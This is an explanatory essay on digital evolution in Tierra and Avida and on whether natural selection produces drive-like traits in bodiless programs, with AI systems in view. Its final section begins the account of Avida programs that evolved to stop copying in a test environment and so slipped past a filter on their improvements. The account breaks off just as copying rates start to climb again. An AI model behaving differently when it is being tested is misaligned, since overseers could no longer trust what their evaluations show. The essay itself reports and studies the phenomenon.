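# Digital evolution and artificial life as evidence that selection creates drives without bodies

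## What are digital organisms, and what are they supposed to show about drives?

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself, with occasional errors, inside a simulated computer where it competes with other programs for memory and processor time. Biologists and computer scientists have studied populations of these programs since about 1990, mainly because evolution runs faster in them than in living things and leaves a complete record. This work is part of artificial life, a field that tries to build lifelike systems.

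Some of these populations evolved traits that nobody had written into them. Some programs evolved to use other programs to get themselves copied. Later programs resisted this, and still later ones exploited cooperative neighbours. In an animal, such traits might well count as signs of a drive, meaning a standing tendency towards an outcome such as staying in existence or gaining resources. But a program has no body to feed or protect. The results are therefore relevant to an old question, whether drives come from having a body or from a history of selection, and to a newer one, whether AI systems, which also lack bodies, could acquire drives.

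### A program that copies itself into free memory

The ecologist Thomas Ray wrote one of the simplest digital organisms to start off Tierra, his simulated computer. *The Tierran Ancestor* (Ray, 1995) describes how it works. The program is 80 instructions long. A short pattern of do-nothing instructions marks its beginning, and a slightly different pattern marks its end. When the simulated processor runs the program, the opening instructions search memory for the two patterns, store their addresses, and subtract one from the other to get the program's length. The program then reserves a free block of memory of that length, and a loop copies the 80 instructions into it one at a time. A final instruction removes the parent's ability to write to the new block and starts the copy running on its own. The parent then reserves another block and repeats the process indefinitely.

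Occasionally an instruction changes by accident. Most such changes do harm or nothing, but sometimes the altered program still works and passes the change on. Because memory is finite, a routine deletes programs, usually the oldest, to keep space free for new ones, according to a summary of Tierra by Ars Electronica, the Austrian festival of art and technology. The original program does not interact directly with its neighbours and competes with them only for memory. Ray wrote it to debug the simulator and gave it no function beyond copying itself.

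A digital organism must both copy itself and evolve. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, set computer viruses aside because they copy themselves but do not evolve. Almost any random change to ordinary machine code yields a program that does not run, so he designed Tierra's language of 32 instructions to tolerate such changes better. In many other simulations of evolution, the "organism" is just a list of numbers and the surrounding software does the copying. *Introduction to Digital Evolution*, an online guide to the field, distinguishes true self-copiers from these by whether a mutation could leave the organism unable to replicate. A mutation could do this to Ray's program, because the copying loop is part of what gets copied.

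### What natural selection requires

Nothing in the theory of natural selection confines it to living things. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. As Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, put them, in slightly more technical words:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
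3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

As long as all three hold, the population evolves. Lewontin pointed out that this requires no particular mechanism of inheritance, so genes are not essential. It doesn't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, its share of the population still rises. He also described experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues evolved bare molecules. They added a single strand of RNA to a mixture of its building blocks and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced variants, and under suitable conditions the faster-copying variants took over. One variant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, it doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute.

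Philosophers have since disputed the wording. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, notes that the third principle requires too much. Suppose tall individuals leave more offspring in one generation, height is inherited, and in the next generation height does not affect success. Fitness was not heritable, yet the population grew taller. Lewontin's own later version avoids this problem by requiring only variation, offspring that resemble their parents, and variants that leave different numbers of offspring. *Increasingly Radical Claims about Heredity and Fitness* (2022) goes further, arguing that selection does not need heredity at all. Digital organisms meet even the demanding versions, so these disputes do not affect whether they qualify. Their programs mutate, and copies inherit the mutations. Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019), in *Fluctuating environments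 select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, stress that what each program does affects whether it survives.

### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose 1% of a population carries a variant that leaves 5% more copies per generation than the rest. The simplest model, which LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* derives for organisms with a single parent, works with odds instead of percentages. The odds are the number of carriers divided by the number of non-carriers. Each generation multiplies them by the ratio of the two reproductive rates, here 1.05:

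odds after t generations = starting odds × 1.05^t

The starting odds are 1 to 99. At 50% of the population the odds are 1 to 1, so they must grow by a factor of 99, and

t = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94.2 generations.

The variant's share grows very unevenly. In the first generation it rises from 1% to about 1.05%, too small a change to notice, and after twenty generations it is still below 3%. Near 50%, it gains more than a percentage point per generation. It takes another 94 generations to go from 50% to 99%. Only the ratio of the rates matters, so the result is the same whether the population is growing or shrinking.

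The figure relies on two simplifications. The model leaves out chance, which often eliminates a new variant while there are only a few copies of it. It also fixes the advantage at 5%. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* gives two conditions under which this is safe: crowding must not change which variant does better, and the variants must not affect one another. A parasite breaks the second condition because its advantage shrinks as its victims become rare.

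Counting copies per generation is a convenient simplification that leaves out how long a generation takes. Godfrey-Smith describes two types that both split in two, one after a day and the other after two days. Every individual leaves two offspring, yet the fast type multiplies by 2 per day and the slow one by √2, or about 1.41. If they start in equal numbers and grow unchecked, the fast type outnumbers the slow by 32 to 1 after ten days. Digital organisms often outcompete others in much the same way, by finishing their copies sooner.

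### Selection by a written score and selection by copying

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways of running selection in a computer. Engineers mostly use the one that resembles horse breeding. A researcher who wants a walking robot writes a fitness function, which scores each variant on, for instance, how far it travels before it falls over. The software then breeds from the high scorers. The other way has no score or target. Programs compete for processor time or storage space, and the descendants of those that manage to copy themselves fill the memory.

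A small experiment shows selection working without scores. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021) describes a program that trains a neural network to output the program's own code, then runs the result as its offspring. Each program that finished produced two altered copies. At most 16 programs could run at once, and once 16 were running, each new program replaced the oldest. The first programs took an average of 175 seconds to copy themselves; over a run of 500 programs, the average fell to 41 seconds.

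Godfrey-Smith remarks that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, and Lewontin's conditions do hold for both. Ray thought the distinction mattered a great deal, because organisms under a preset score cannot discover ways of succeeding that the programmer never thought of. The question of drives gives another reason to side with Ray. If a researcher awards copies to whichever programs last longest, and the population then evolves programs that last, the researcher chose the outcome. The result is therefore weaker evidence that selection creates drives than it would be if the researcher had not rewarded lasting.

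The line is not perfectly sharp, though, because someone always writes the rules of the simulated world, including the rule for deleting programs. Avida, the best-known successor to Tierra, falls in between. Its programs copy themselves, but *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003) reports that the system can also reward them with extra processor time for performing logical operations chosen by the experimenters. The experimenters are partly responsible for a trait that earns such a reward, but not for one that no rule rewards and that spreads only because its carriers leave more copies.

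### Real evolution or a picture of it

The biologist Francisco Ayala raised a blunter doubt with O'Neill: "Computers can give you only what you put in". This is fair about the rules of the world but less convincing about the traits, since Ray put in 80 instructions for copying and nothing about parasites. The objection also bears on whether these systems really evolve or only depict evolution, which matters more here than it usually would. An animated film of a wingless bird flying is no evidence that flight needs no wings, and digital organisms can likewise show what drives require only if they really evolve.

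Most people who work with digital organisms hold that they really do evolve. Canino-Koning and colleagues call such studies actual instances of evolution on an artificial substrate. The biologist Richard Lenski, who has worked with both bacteria and Avida, told O'Neill that the system is both an instance and a model of evolution, since its populations adapt and can also be used to test general principles. *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007) argues similarly that because a simulation always captures some properties of its target and omits others, digital evolution can simulate organic evolution while also being a case of evolution itself. The philosopher Parke warns against ranking evidence in principle by whether it comes from an experiment or a simulation.

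All this seems right, but it shows only that the evolution is real. A program could really have evolved and still have only something that resembles a drive.

### The argument against the embodiment thesis

The embodiment thesis is the claim that real drives require a living body that must keep itself going. On this view hunger is a drive because an animal that does not eat falls apart, whereas a program has nothing at stake in whether it goes on running. The argument from digital organisms runs against it:

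1. Digital organisms have no body and no metabolism, that is, they do not use energy to build and maintain themselves.
2. Populations of digital organisms evolved traits that work like drives to survive and to exploit others.
3. Natural selection explains why the programs have those traits.
4. Therefore, a body is not necessary for drives.

Digital organisms are offered as a counterexample to the claim that every drive needs a body. One bodiless thing with a drive, however simple, would disprove that claim, so digital organisms don't have to be typical of anything. The counterexample works only if they are bodiless and have drives, and both are open to doubt.

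Ray described processor time as the counterpart of energy and memory as the counterpart of space, and he wrote of the programs' "metabolic" activity, using the quotation marks himself. Robert Pennock, a philosopher on the Avida team, reviewed the usual marks of life for Discover (2005) and said of metabolism, "Maybe not quite yet, but getting pretty close." Someone who takes these comparisons literally will reject step 1. The programs would then no longer be a counterexample to the embodiment thesis, but the thesis would have to allow that software can have a body of sorts.

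Step 2 looks like the safest step. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports parasites, then programs immune to them, then parasites that got around the immunity, all descended from one ancestor. But step 2 concerns traits that work like drives, while step 4 concerns drives themselves, so the argument needs an unstated premise that whatever works like a drive is a drive. The embodiment thesis denies that premise, which is why it includes the word "real". Defending the premise would take an account of what a drive is, which more examples of parasites would not provide.

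Step 3 isn't needed for the inference. If the programs have drives and lack bodies, then drives don't require bodies, wherever the drives came from. Step 3 is useful because it addresses Ayala's worry that the experimenter supplied the traits, and because it supports a separate conclusion about the origin of drives.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Three claims about drives are easily confused, though none implies another: that drives don't require a body, that selection is sufficient to produce them, and that selection is necessary to produce them. Experiments with digital organisms are much more relevant to some of these claims than to others.

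Digital organisms could most directly support the claim that drives don't require a body, because one good example would be enough. People still disagree about whether these programs are a good example, mostly because they disagree about what "body" and "drive" mean.

The claim that selection is sufficient for drives covers every population under selection, while a successful case shows only that selection can produce them. The unqualified claim is hard to believe. Spiegelman's RNA evolved by selection, but few people would say it had a drive to copy itself. Schmidgall's programs only got faster, because mutation could alter just a few numerical settings of the network and its training, and no change to those settings could have produced a parasite. It is more plausible that selection leads to drive-like traits when mutation can produce them and they help organisms reproduce in their surroundings.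 This narrower claim is well suited to experiment, because researchers can run many populations from the same ancestor, change the surroundings, or leave mutation running while switching selection off, and see whether the traits still appear.

Digital organisms can provide little evidence for the claim that drives require selection. Switching selection off might show that a trait does not arise without it in that system. It could not rule out other origins, such as deliberate programming, learning within a lifetime, or gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their numerical parameters in the direction that improves a score. A single drive with no history of selection behind it would refute the claim, but researchers would have to look for one in systems that did not evolve.

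## How did the programs in Tierra come to exploit one another?

Ray began each run of Tierra with a single copy of his 80-instruction program in a block of memory he called the soup, which had room for about 60,000 instructions. The program copied itself, its copies did the same, and after about 400,000 executed instructions, some 375 copies had filled the soup to its working limit. Much shorter programs with no copying code usually appeared within the first few million executed instructions. They reproduced by running their neighbours' copying code. How much of this selection explains depends on how easy Ray's rules had already made it.

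### The rules of the soup

Tierra is a computer simulated in software. Ray ran his programs inside it partly to keep them from spreading like a virus, since the real machine handles them only as data. Each program has its own simulated processor, with a few registers (small stores that each hold one number) and a pointer to the next instruction.

Tierra's language has 32 instructions, each five bits long. In ordinary machine code, an instruction often contains a number, such as a memory address, so there can be billions of distinct instructions. Ray (1995), in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*, suspected that this is one reason random changes nearly always break ordinary code, though he had no data to show it. He left such numbers out of Tierra's instructions, and a flipped bit always turns one valid instruction into another.

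Without addresses, a program needs another way to jump from one part of itself to another. Ray modelled his method on the way molecules bind when their shapes match. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing when they run, and serve as the 0s and 1s of short labels. If a jump instruction is followed by the pattern 0001, the machine searches outwards in both directions for the nearest 1110, the same pattern with every digit flipped, and continues from there. The search usually covers 200 to 400 instructions, several times the length of a program, so when a program lacks the label, the machine may find it in a different program.

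The processor can then run the code it has found. A program can write only in its own block of memory and in the block it has reserved for its offspring, but it can read and run any other program's code.

Ray's slicer routine gives the programs short turns on the real processor. The experimenter decides how the length of a turn depends on the length of the program. If all turns are equal, short programs have the advantage because they have fewer instructions to copy. If turns grow in proportion to program length, size alone gives no advantage.

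Once the soup is about 80% full, a routine that Ray called the reaper deletes whichever program is at the top of a queue. Newborn programs join at the bottom and rise as the reaper removes those above them, so the risk of deletion generally grows with age. A program also moves up one place when it makes an error, such as failing to find a label it searches for, unless the program ahead of it has made more errors. Two of the instructions are hard to execute without an error, and a program that runs one of them successfully can move down a place. Deletion takes away a program's processor and its claim to its block, but its code stays in the soup until something overwrites it.

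Variation comes mainly from flipped bits. Tierra flips about one bit in the soup for every 10,000 steps, and another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. At those rates, between one in 12 and one in 31 of the ancestor's offspring contains a copying error. The processors also occasionally miscalculate, such as by adding two instead of one.

Ray consistently compared processor time to energy, but he changed his analogy for memory. He first compared it to space, then called it the "material" resource in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* (Ray, 1994). A year later, he compared memory to space again and treated information as the material. The analogy guided the design, but what evolved does not depend on which version one prefers.

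### One wrong digit

The parasite arose from the way Ray laid out the ancestor's code. The last 40 of its 80 instructions contain the copying procedure, which has its own label, 1100. The earlier part of the program calls this procedure by searching for the label, and when the copying is done the processor returns to the point of the call. The first copy takes 839 steps and later copies take 813, because the program measures itself only once.

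The label for the copying procedure, 1100, differs by a single digit from the label for the end of the program, 1110. If a mutation flips that digit, the program meets a false end marker partway through and calculates its length as 45. It then gives its offspring only the first 45 instructions, which do not include the copying procedure. This shortened offspring is the parasite, and it reproduces as follows:

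1. It measures itself, correctly this time, and reserves a block of 45 instructions.
2. It calls the procedure labelled 1100. It contains no such label, so the search continues into the surrounding memory and finds the label in a neighbour.
3. The parasite's processor runs the neighbour's copying procedure. The procedure copies whatever the registers point to, and these registers hold the parasite's address and length, so it copies the parasite.
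4. The procedure ends, the processor returns to the parasite, and the parasite sets its offspring running and starts again.

The parasite takes no code or processor time from the host and harms it only by competing for memory. If no host is within range, the call in step 2 fails and the parasite makes no copy. Each failed call also counts as an error and moves the parasite closer to deletion. The parasite therefore cannot live alone or permanently replace its hosts. When Ray put parasites and ancestors together with mutation switched off, their numbers rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey. The parasites died off as hosts became scarce, and the hosts then recovered.

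The parasite's advantage comes from being short. The ancestor's copying loop takes ten steps for each instruction it copies, so leaving out 35 instructions saves about 350 of the 813 steps. If all programs get equal turns, the parasite needs only about 57% as long as the ancestor to make a copy. But if turns are proportional to length, the parasite also gets only 45/80, or 56%, of the ancestor's processor time, and the gain almost disappears. Ray studied these interactions in detail only in communities where the rules favoured short programs. Those rules rewarded parasitism only indirectly, because it was a quick way for a program to become shorter.

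A parasite could also arise easily by chance. Flipping one particular bit of the ancestor's 400 is enough to produce one, so selection only had to preserve the first parasite, not assemble it piece by piece. At Ray's rates, copying errors alone would produce that flip once in every 5,000 to 12,500 births. With a birth about every 820 steps, that is once every 4 to 10 million steps. Ray saw parasites somewhat sooner, as expected, because background mutations add to the rate and other changes can also produce parasites.

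### From resistance to cheating

Some of the ancestor's descendants, 79 instructions long, resisted the parasite. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little before it vanished. In freely evolving runs, programs of this length sometimes dominated the soup for long periods, while parasites kept appearing but failed to spread.

Occasionally parasites of 51 instructions overcame the hosts' resistance. Ray tested fifteen variants of that length against one resistant host, and only one could invade. It descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with one instruction replaced by seven of unknown origin. In 1991 Ray could say only that it had evolved some way around the resistance. In his 1994 summary he added that parasites can do this by measuring themselves again before each copy, which suggests that resistant hosts somehow left the wrong measurements in the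 parasite's registers.

Other hosts, which Ray called hyper-parasites, went further and used parasites to reproduce. The one he described is 80 instructions long and differs from the ancestor in 19 of them, but it exploits parasites through two changes. Its copying procedure jumps to its own reproduction loop instead of returning the processor to the program that called it. It also measures itself again after every copy, which puts its own address and length into the registers. A parasite that calls this procedure makes one copy of itself, and then its processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. Ray wrote that the hyper-parasite "deceives" the parasite, which here means that it replaces the address and length in the parasite's registers.

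The ordinary parasite uses only its host's code, while the hyper-parasite takes over another program's processor. The hyper-parasite can also reproduce without a parasite to capture, whereas the parasite can't reproduce without a host. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and filled the soup with their close relatives.

In these uniform communities, programs of 61 instructions evolved that could reproduce only in clusters. After making a copy, such a program jumps to a label to measure itself again, but the label is at its end rather than its beginning. If a similar program sits directly in front of it in memory, the search finds that neighbour's label instead, and the processor runs past the neighbour's end to the first program's beginning. A program without such a neighbour fails. Ray thought selection favoured shorter code here. The clustered programs used labels of three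 digits instead of four, which leaves only eight possible labels, and sharing jumps with neighbours helped them manage with so few.

The arrangement left a gap where a processor passed from one program to the next, and programs of 27 instructions, which Ray called cheaters, evolved that fit into it. When a processor crossed the gap, it ran the cheater's code, which loaded the cheater's address and length into the registers and sent the processor to the next program, past the point where that program would have measured itself. The next program then copied the cheater.

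This whole sequence took about a billion steps, and not every run completed it. Ray wrote in 1994 that resistance evolved in some runs and that hyper-parasites "sometimes" evolved. The papers describe what each type did in more detail than how often it appeared.

### Copying faster and lasting longer

Hunger and fear help keep an animal alive, so their nearest equivalent in Tierra would be a trait that delays deletion by the reaper. A trait that only speeds up copying is a poor match for self-preservation, because a program can leave many copies and still be deleted early.

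Almost everything that evolved in Tierra affected copying. The parasite has less code to copy, and the hyper-parasite and the cheater make other processors copy them. The parasite never damages its host, so resistance is less like self-defence than it looks. It removes a competitor from the soup, but the resistant program still rises through the queue like any other.

A program can delay deletion only by avoiding errors and by running the two difficult instructions successfully. Selection did remove programs that made many errors, and Ray noted that vigorous programs last longer. But the ancestor had little to improve, since Ray recorded no errors in its first two copies. The shortest self-copying program that later evolved, at 22 instructions, was more error-prone. One of its instructions fails the first time it runs, which can move the program one place closer to deletion in the queue.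 But it copies itself in 146 steps, which more than made up for the error.

Another evolved program, which Ray found at the end of a run of fifteen billion steps, comes closer to a drive for resources. It is 36 instructions long, but it doubles its calculated length before reserving memory, so each offspring receives a block of 72. The slicer in this run allotted processor time in proportion to block size, so the program got twice as much as it would have without the doubling. The doubling also disrupted its copying loop, which counts down from the program's length, and the evolved loop compensates by counting down twice as fast. The program got more of a scarce resource by exploiting the rule for allocating it, but it used the extra time to copy itself faster, and Ray did not report that it lasted any longer.

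These results partly reflect the kind of death Ray built in. Ray explained that a self-copying program is an endless loop that would run forever, so designers generally have to add death. In similar systems, Barton-Davis dropped the queue and made processors less reliable with age until the program died, while Gray allowed each program six attempts at reproduction. Skipper supplied an instruction that kills any program that runs it, so programs gained by carrying the instruction without running it and getting others to run it. Selection can affect survival much more under a rule like Skipper's than under a queue that mostly follows age. Tierra is therefore good evidence about exploitation, but it hardly tests whether selection produces a tendency to stay in existence.

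### Shorter programs and fewer surprises

Ray next measured how far selection could improve copying. He ran Tierra at eight mutation rates, under rules that favoured short programs. When mutation affected half or more of the programs in each generation, communities often died out. Programs improved fastest when it affected one in four. The best of these runs produced the 22-instruction program, which copied itself in less than a fifth of the steps the ancestor needed. Other runs with the same settings but different random numbers stopped at 27 or 30 instructions, even when Ray let them run much longer.

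Ray later repeated the experiment in four versions of the machine language, which differed mainly in how numbers moved between registers. The shortest programs averaged about 35% of their ancestor's length in two of the languages, and 48% and 60% in the other two. Ray couldn't tell which details were responsible, but the difference means that a seemingly minor choice can determine how much evolves.

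Some of the longer programs that survived copied two or three instructions before checking whether they had finished, a technique programmers call unrolling the loop. In one language, a 43-instruction program that did this spent 3.3 steps on each instruction it copied, compared with about 5 for the shortest programs and 8.4 for the ancestor. In a separate experiment, Ray and Thearling gave the ancestor two processors that shared the copying. Its descendants evolved to use as many as sixteen, the most the system allowed.

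Ray reported that once programs had reached these designs, running the system longer did not seem to produce significant further evolution. In most of the runs comparing the four languages, parasites died out before the halfway point, and they disappeared sooner in the languages where programs became most compact. Ray's explanation was that very compact code makes it harder for new interactions to evolve. With less mutation, and so slower compaction, parasites persisted through a run of a billion steps, disappearing when hosts became resistant and returning when the resistance failed. Nine of the ten types that each reached at least a fifth of the population in that run were parasites.

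When turns were proportional to length, programs stayed near 80 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then grew to between about 400 and 800 instructions within another million or two. After that, the dominant types kept changing, but Ray never saw a community shift to clearly shorter or longer programs. He had little reason to exaggerate the slowdown, because Tierra was his own system and he had hoped it would produce something like the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian period.

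Selection for fast copying made parasites successful, but it also produced compact communities in which they tended to disappear, so the advantage of exploitation did not last. These runs offer little support for the idea that selection pushes steadily towards stronger drives.

### What Ray put in and what selection added

Ayala's complaint that computers return only what people put into them is partly justified here. Ray wrote an ancestor whose copying procedure other programs could call. He let programs run each other's code and let their searches cross from one program into the next. If he had confined each search to the program that started it, the 45-instruction parasite could never have reproduced. Ray himself wrote in the 1991 paper that the operating system and the instruction set determine which interactions are possible, and he gave parasites and hosts as an example.

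Tierra's rules allow parasitism but do not reward it, since no rule counts parasites or gives them extra time for being parasites. The rules also permitted arrangements that Ray never saw evolve. He once cut the ancestor by hand into two overlapping programs, of 46 and 64 instructions, that could reproduce together but not alone. He did not know whether such partnerships had ever arisen on their own, so an interaction evidently does not always appear just because the rules allow it. Ray also does not seem to have kept adjusting the system until parasites appeared. By his account, these results came from the first ancestor he wrote, in the first instruction set he designed.

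The cheaters and hyper-parasites are harder to trace to Ray than the first parasite, which was one flipped bit away from code he had written. A hyper-parasite benefits fully from its trait only if there are parasites to capture, and a cheater needs cooperating programs to sit between. Earlier evolution, not Ray, had produced the conditions that made these traits useful. This is what Ray meant when he wrote that the programs "invent their own fitness functions".

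The evidence that selection, rather than luck, spread these traits comes mostly from Ray's tests of one type against another. The same parasite persisted beside the ancestor but died out beside resistant hosts, and only one of the fifteen longer parasites could invade. In both cases, reproductive success depended on a specific difference in code, and programs passed such differences on to their copies, which meets the usual definitions of natural selection. This supports the narrower claim that selection leads to drive-like traits when mutation can produce them and they help their carriers reproduce. In Tierra, those traits were ways of exploiting other programs, and a single mutation could produce the first of them.

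A direct comparison would let programs mutate while preventing any type from reproducing faster than another. Ray described this as a thought experiment and reasoned that, without selection, the population would spread evenly through all possible programs and build up no structure. The experiment is hard to run in Tierra because the programs copy themselves, so a mutation that damages a program's copying loop puts that program at a disadvantage whatever the experimenter intends.

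## What did Avida's programs evolve, and what happened when selection was blocked?

Most of what evolved in Tierra depended on programs running one another's code. Avida prevents this, but it can give programs more processor speed for solving logic problems. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes Avida as the most widely used digital system for studying evolution.

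In 1992 the physicist Christoph Adami wanted Tierra's programs to evolve solutions to mathematical problems, such as adding two numbers, without being told how. He gave extra processor time to programs that output correct answers. This worked for simple problems, but Ofria and Wilke report in their paper *Avida* that Tierra limited what he could study. In 1993 Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began building the Avida system to replace it.

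### A private memory for each program

In Core World, a 1990 forerunner of Tierra, programs could write into each other's code, and soon no working self-copier was left. Tierra's programs could only read and run each other's code. Avida's programs can't do either, because each has its own memory and virtual processor. A program looking for a label searches only its own code, which rules out parasites like Tierra's.

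An Avida program copies itself much as Ray's ancestor did, except that it enlarges its memory to make room for the copy and then splits the new part off. The copy instruction occasionally writes a random instruction instead of the right one, and the split can add or drop an instruction. The usual language has 26 instructions, and any sequence of them will run.

Avida's programs occupy a grid, one to a cell. A newborn program goes into a nearby cell and kills any program already there. In the standard set-up, programs die no other way, so a program can do almost nothing to protect itself, and reproducing puts it at risk. In the best-known Avida experiment, a newborn could land in any of the eight neighbouring cells or in its parent's own. If all nine were equally likely, each birth had a one-in-nine chance of killing the parent. Another common rule replaces the oldest program in the neighbourhood,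 and Ofria and Wilke report that under this rule the parent dies in 40% of births. Other things being equal, a program would last longer if it copied itself less, but selection favours fast copying anyway. An ordinary Avida run is therefore no better than Tierra as a test of whether selection produces a tendency to stay in existence.

### What a task is worth

A program can read 32-bit numbers and write out a result. If the result is correct for a logic task that the experimenter rewards, Avida raises the program's merit, which sets how fast its processor runs compared with the others. A program with twice the merit executes twice as many instructions in the same period.

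Most of the tasks combine two inputs digit by digit. NAND gives 0 where both inputs have a 1, and 1 everywhere else, so 1100 and 1010 give 0111. EQU, short for "equals", gives 1 where the digits agree and 0 where they differ, so the same inputs give 1001. NAND is the only logic operation in the language, so programs have to build the other tasks out of it. EQU needs at least five NANDs.

The usual reward for a task that needs *n* NANDs is to multiply merit by 2ⁿ. NOT, which swaps 0s and 1s, and NAND itself need one each and double a program's merit, while EQU multiplies it by 32. A program can collect each reward once in its life. Avida also gives longer programs proportionally more processor time, so the expected copying rate is

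copying rate = length × merit / instructions executed per copy.

The ancestor in that experiment was 50 instructions long and executed 189 to make a copy. With a merit of 1, its replication rate was 50 × 1 / 189, or about 0.265. Suppose a descendant of the same length performs NOT, which doubles its merit but adds ten steps. Its rate is 50 × 2 / 199, or about 0.503, which is 1.9 times the ancestor's. Performing NOT would raise the rate as long as it added fewer than 189 steps.

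In the simple model of selection described earlier, a variant with a 90% advantage would grow from 1% of the population to half in about seven generations, compared with 94 for a 5% advantage. The spread takes longer on a grid because offspring land next to their parents and soon compete with their own relatives.

A program that performs all nine rewarded tasks has a merit of 2²⁵, about 33.6 million. Avida divides a fixed supply of instructions among the programs according to their relative merit, so this program does not run millions of times faster once its neighbours can perform the same tasks.

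### Fifty attempts at the hardest task

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used these rewards to study how complex abilities evolve. They chose EQU because it was the hardest of the nine tasks. The shortest program they could write to perform it had 19 instructions and could not copy itself.

Each population began with 3,600 identical copies of the ancestor. Fifteen of the ancestor's 50 instructions did the copying, and the other 35 did nothing. It could not perform any task, and no single mutation could enable it to perform even the easiest one. The populations evolved for as long as the ancestor would take to go through nearly 16,000 generations. The researchers varied only which tasks earned a reward.

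| Tasks rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler tasks | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines 36 different sets of rewards, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once under every set, so no particular simpler task was essential. But EQU never evolved when none of the simpler tasks was rewarded, even though those populations tested about 21.5 million different programs each on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine tasks were rewarded.

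Avida records every birth, which let the researchers trace one successful line of descent mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step, counting only births where the offspring differed from its parent. The program that first performed it had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. Twenty-two of those 35 were also needed for simpler tasks. The mutation one step before EQU appeared had knocked out NAND and cut the program's expected copying rate by more than half. Only two programs ever had that damaged code. Yet EQU depended on the harmful mutation, because the program that first performed EQU could no longer do so when the researchers reversed it.

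In every population that evolved EQU, the parent of the first program to perform it could already do at least four simpler tasks. Selection had kept the code for those tasks because each one was rewarded, and later mutations reused it. In the populations where only EQU was rewarded, mutations could still produce the same pieces, but selection did not preserve them.

In the third set of populations, any program that performed EQU would have run 32 times faster, but none evolved it. Selection cannot favour a trait, however useful, until it exists in some form. This presumably applies to any elaborate drive too.

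Lenski and colleagues expected critics to say they had biased the experiment by choosing a task that could be built from simpler useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this. That is a good reply if the question is how complex traits arise, but it does not help the argument about drives, because EQU is an ability the researchers chose to reward. They did not supply the code for it, however, and in this respect the result goes well beyond Tierra's first parasite, which differed from Ray's own program by a single flipped bit.

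Ofria later ran the experiment again with a limited supply of numbers, so that a task earned a smaller reward as more programs performed it. He told Discover that every population evolved EQU, in about a fifth of the time. He suspected that the limit let several types of program coexist, and that more types meant more chances of success.

### Parasites that the researchers supplied

Avida also has parasites, but they carry their own copying code and run it on the host's processor, whereas parasites in Tierra ran the host's copying code on their own processors. An Avida parasite can enter a host only if both perform at least one of the same logic tasks, and a host can carry only one parasite. Once inside, the parasite runs alongside the host's program and usually takes 80% of the host's processor time, according to the International Society for Artificial Life. If nothing else changes, a host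 left with 20% needs five times as long to copy itself.

The researchers wrote the rules of infection and put in the first parasites, so selection did not produce parasitism. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* (2023) notes that free-living programs in Avida cannot evolve into parasites, or parasites into free-living programs. The tasks that hosts and parasites perform can evolve.

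In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) used such parasites to test whether EQU would evolve when it brought no greater reward than an easy task. A host had to perform at least one of the nine tasks to obtain resources, but all nine brought the same reward. Each population started from a single host that performed only NOT. Fifty populations evolved alone. In another 50, the researchers early on added 400 parasites that also performed only NOT. EQU evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of those without.

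A host can escape a parasite by giving up the task they share and living off another. Hosts could have switched back and forth between equally simple tasks, such as NOT and NAND, but Zaman and colleagues found that returning to an abandoned task gave little protection. Most hosts performed a single task, but parasites often came to perform four or five, including ones that many hosts had abandoned. The tasks that parasites could not yet perform tended to be the harder ones, which helps explain why hosts evolved to perform harder tasks.

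Several further experiments supported this explanation. In one, the researchers picked a single resistant host, then a single parasite that could infect it, and repeated this for 50 rounds, so that a varied population of parasites never built up. The hosts ended up no more complex than those that had evolved alone. In another, hosts faced a varied set of parasites that could not evolve in response to them. These hosts evolved to perform harder tasks than hosts without parasites, but not as hard as when both sides could evolve. When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through a run, the hosts ended up performing simpler tasks than hosts that still had parasites.

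In hosts that had evolved with parasites, mutations that swapped one task for another were also more than ten times as common as in hosts that had evolved alone. A lineage that could easily switch tasks was more likely to survive the next wave of parasites.

Here, unlike in 2003, no rule gave programs an extra reward for EQU. EQU became useful because of what other programs had evolved to do. The resistance is closer to self-defence than anything in Tierra, where a parasite took no processor time from its host. But it protects only the host's rate of copying, and a resistant host still can't stop a newborn program from replacing it.

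In some versions of Avida, survival depends on behaviour. Fortuna and colleagues describe set-ups in which a mutation can give a program an attack instruction that kills a neighbour and takes part of its resources. Selection then favours prey whose behaviour keeps them from being eaten. Ofria once created this kind of danger accidentally.

### The programs that stopped copying under test

Ofria was studying how programs evolve to cope with high mutation rates. These programs can improve by performing tasks, which speeds up their copying, or by becoming less easily damaged by mutations. He wanted to study only the second, so he tried to stop copying rates from improving. Lehman and colleagues tell the story in their collection of anecdotes about digital evolution.

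He set Avida to pause whenever a mutation occurred and run the mutant alone in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, Avida deleted it. Otherwise it stayed in the population. This should have kept copying rates from rising, and at first it did, but then they began to climb.

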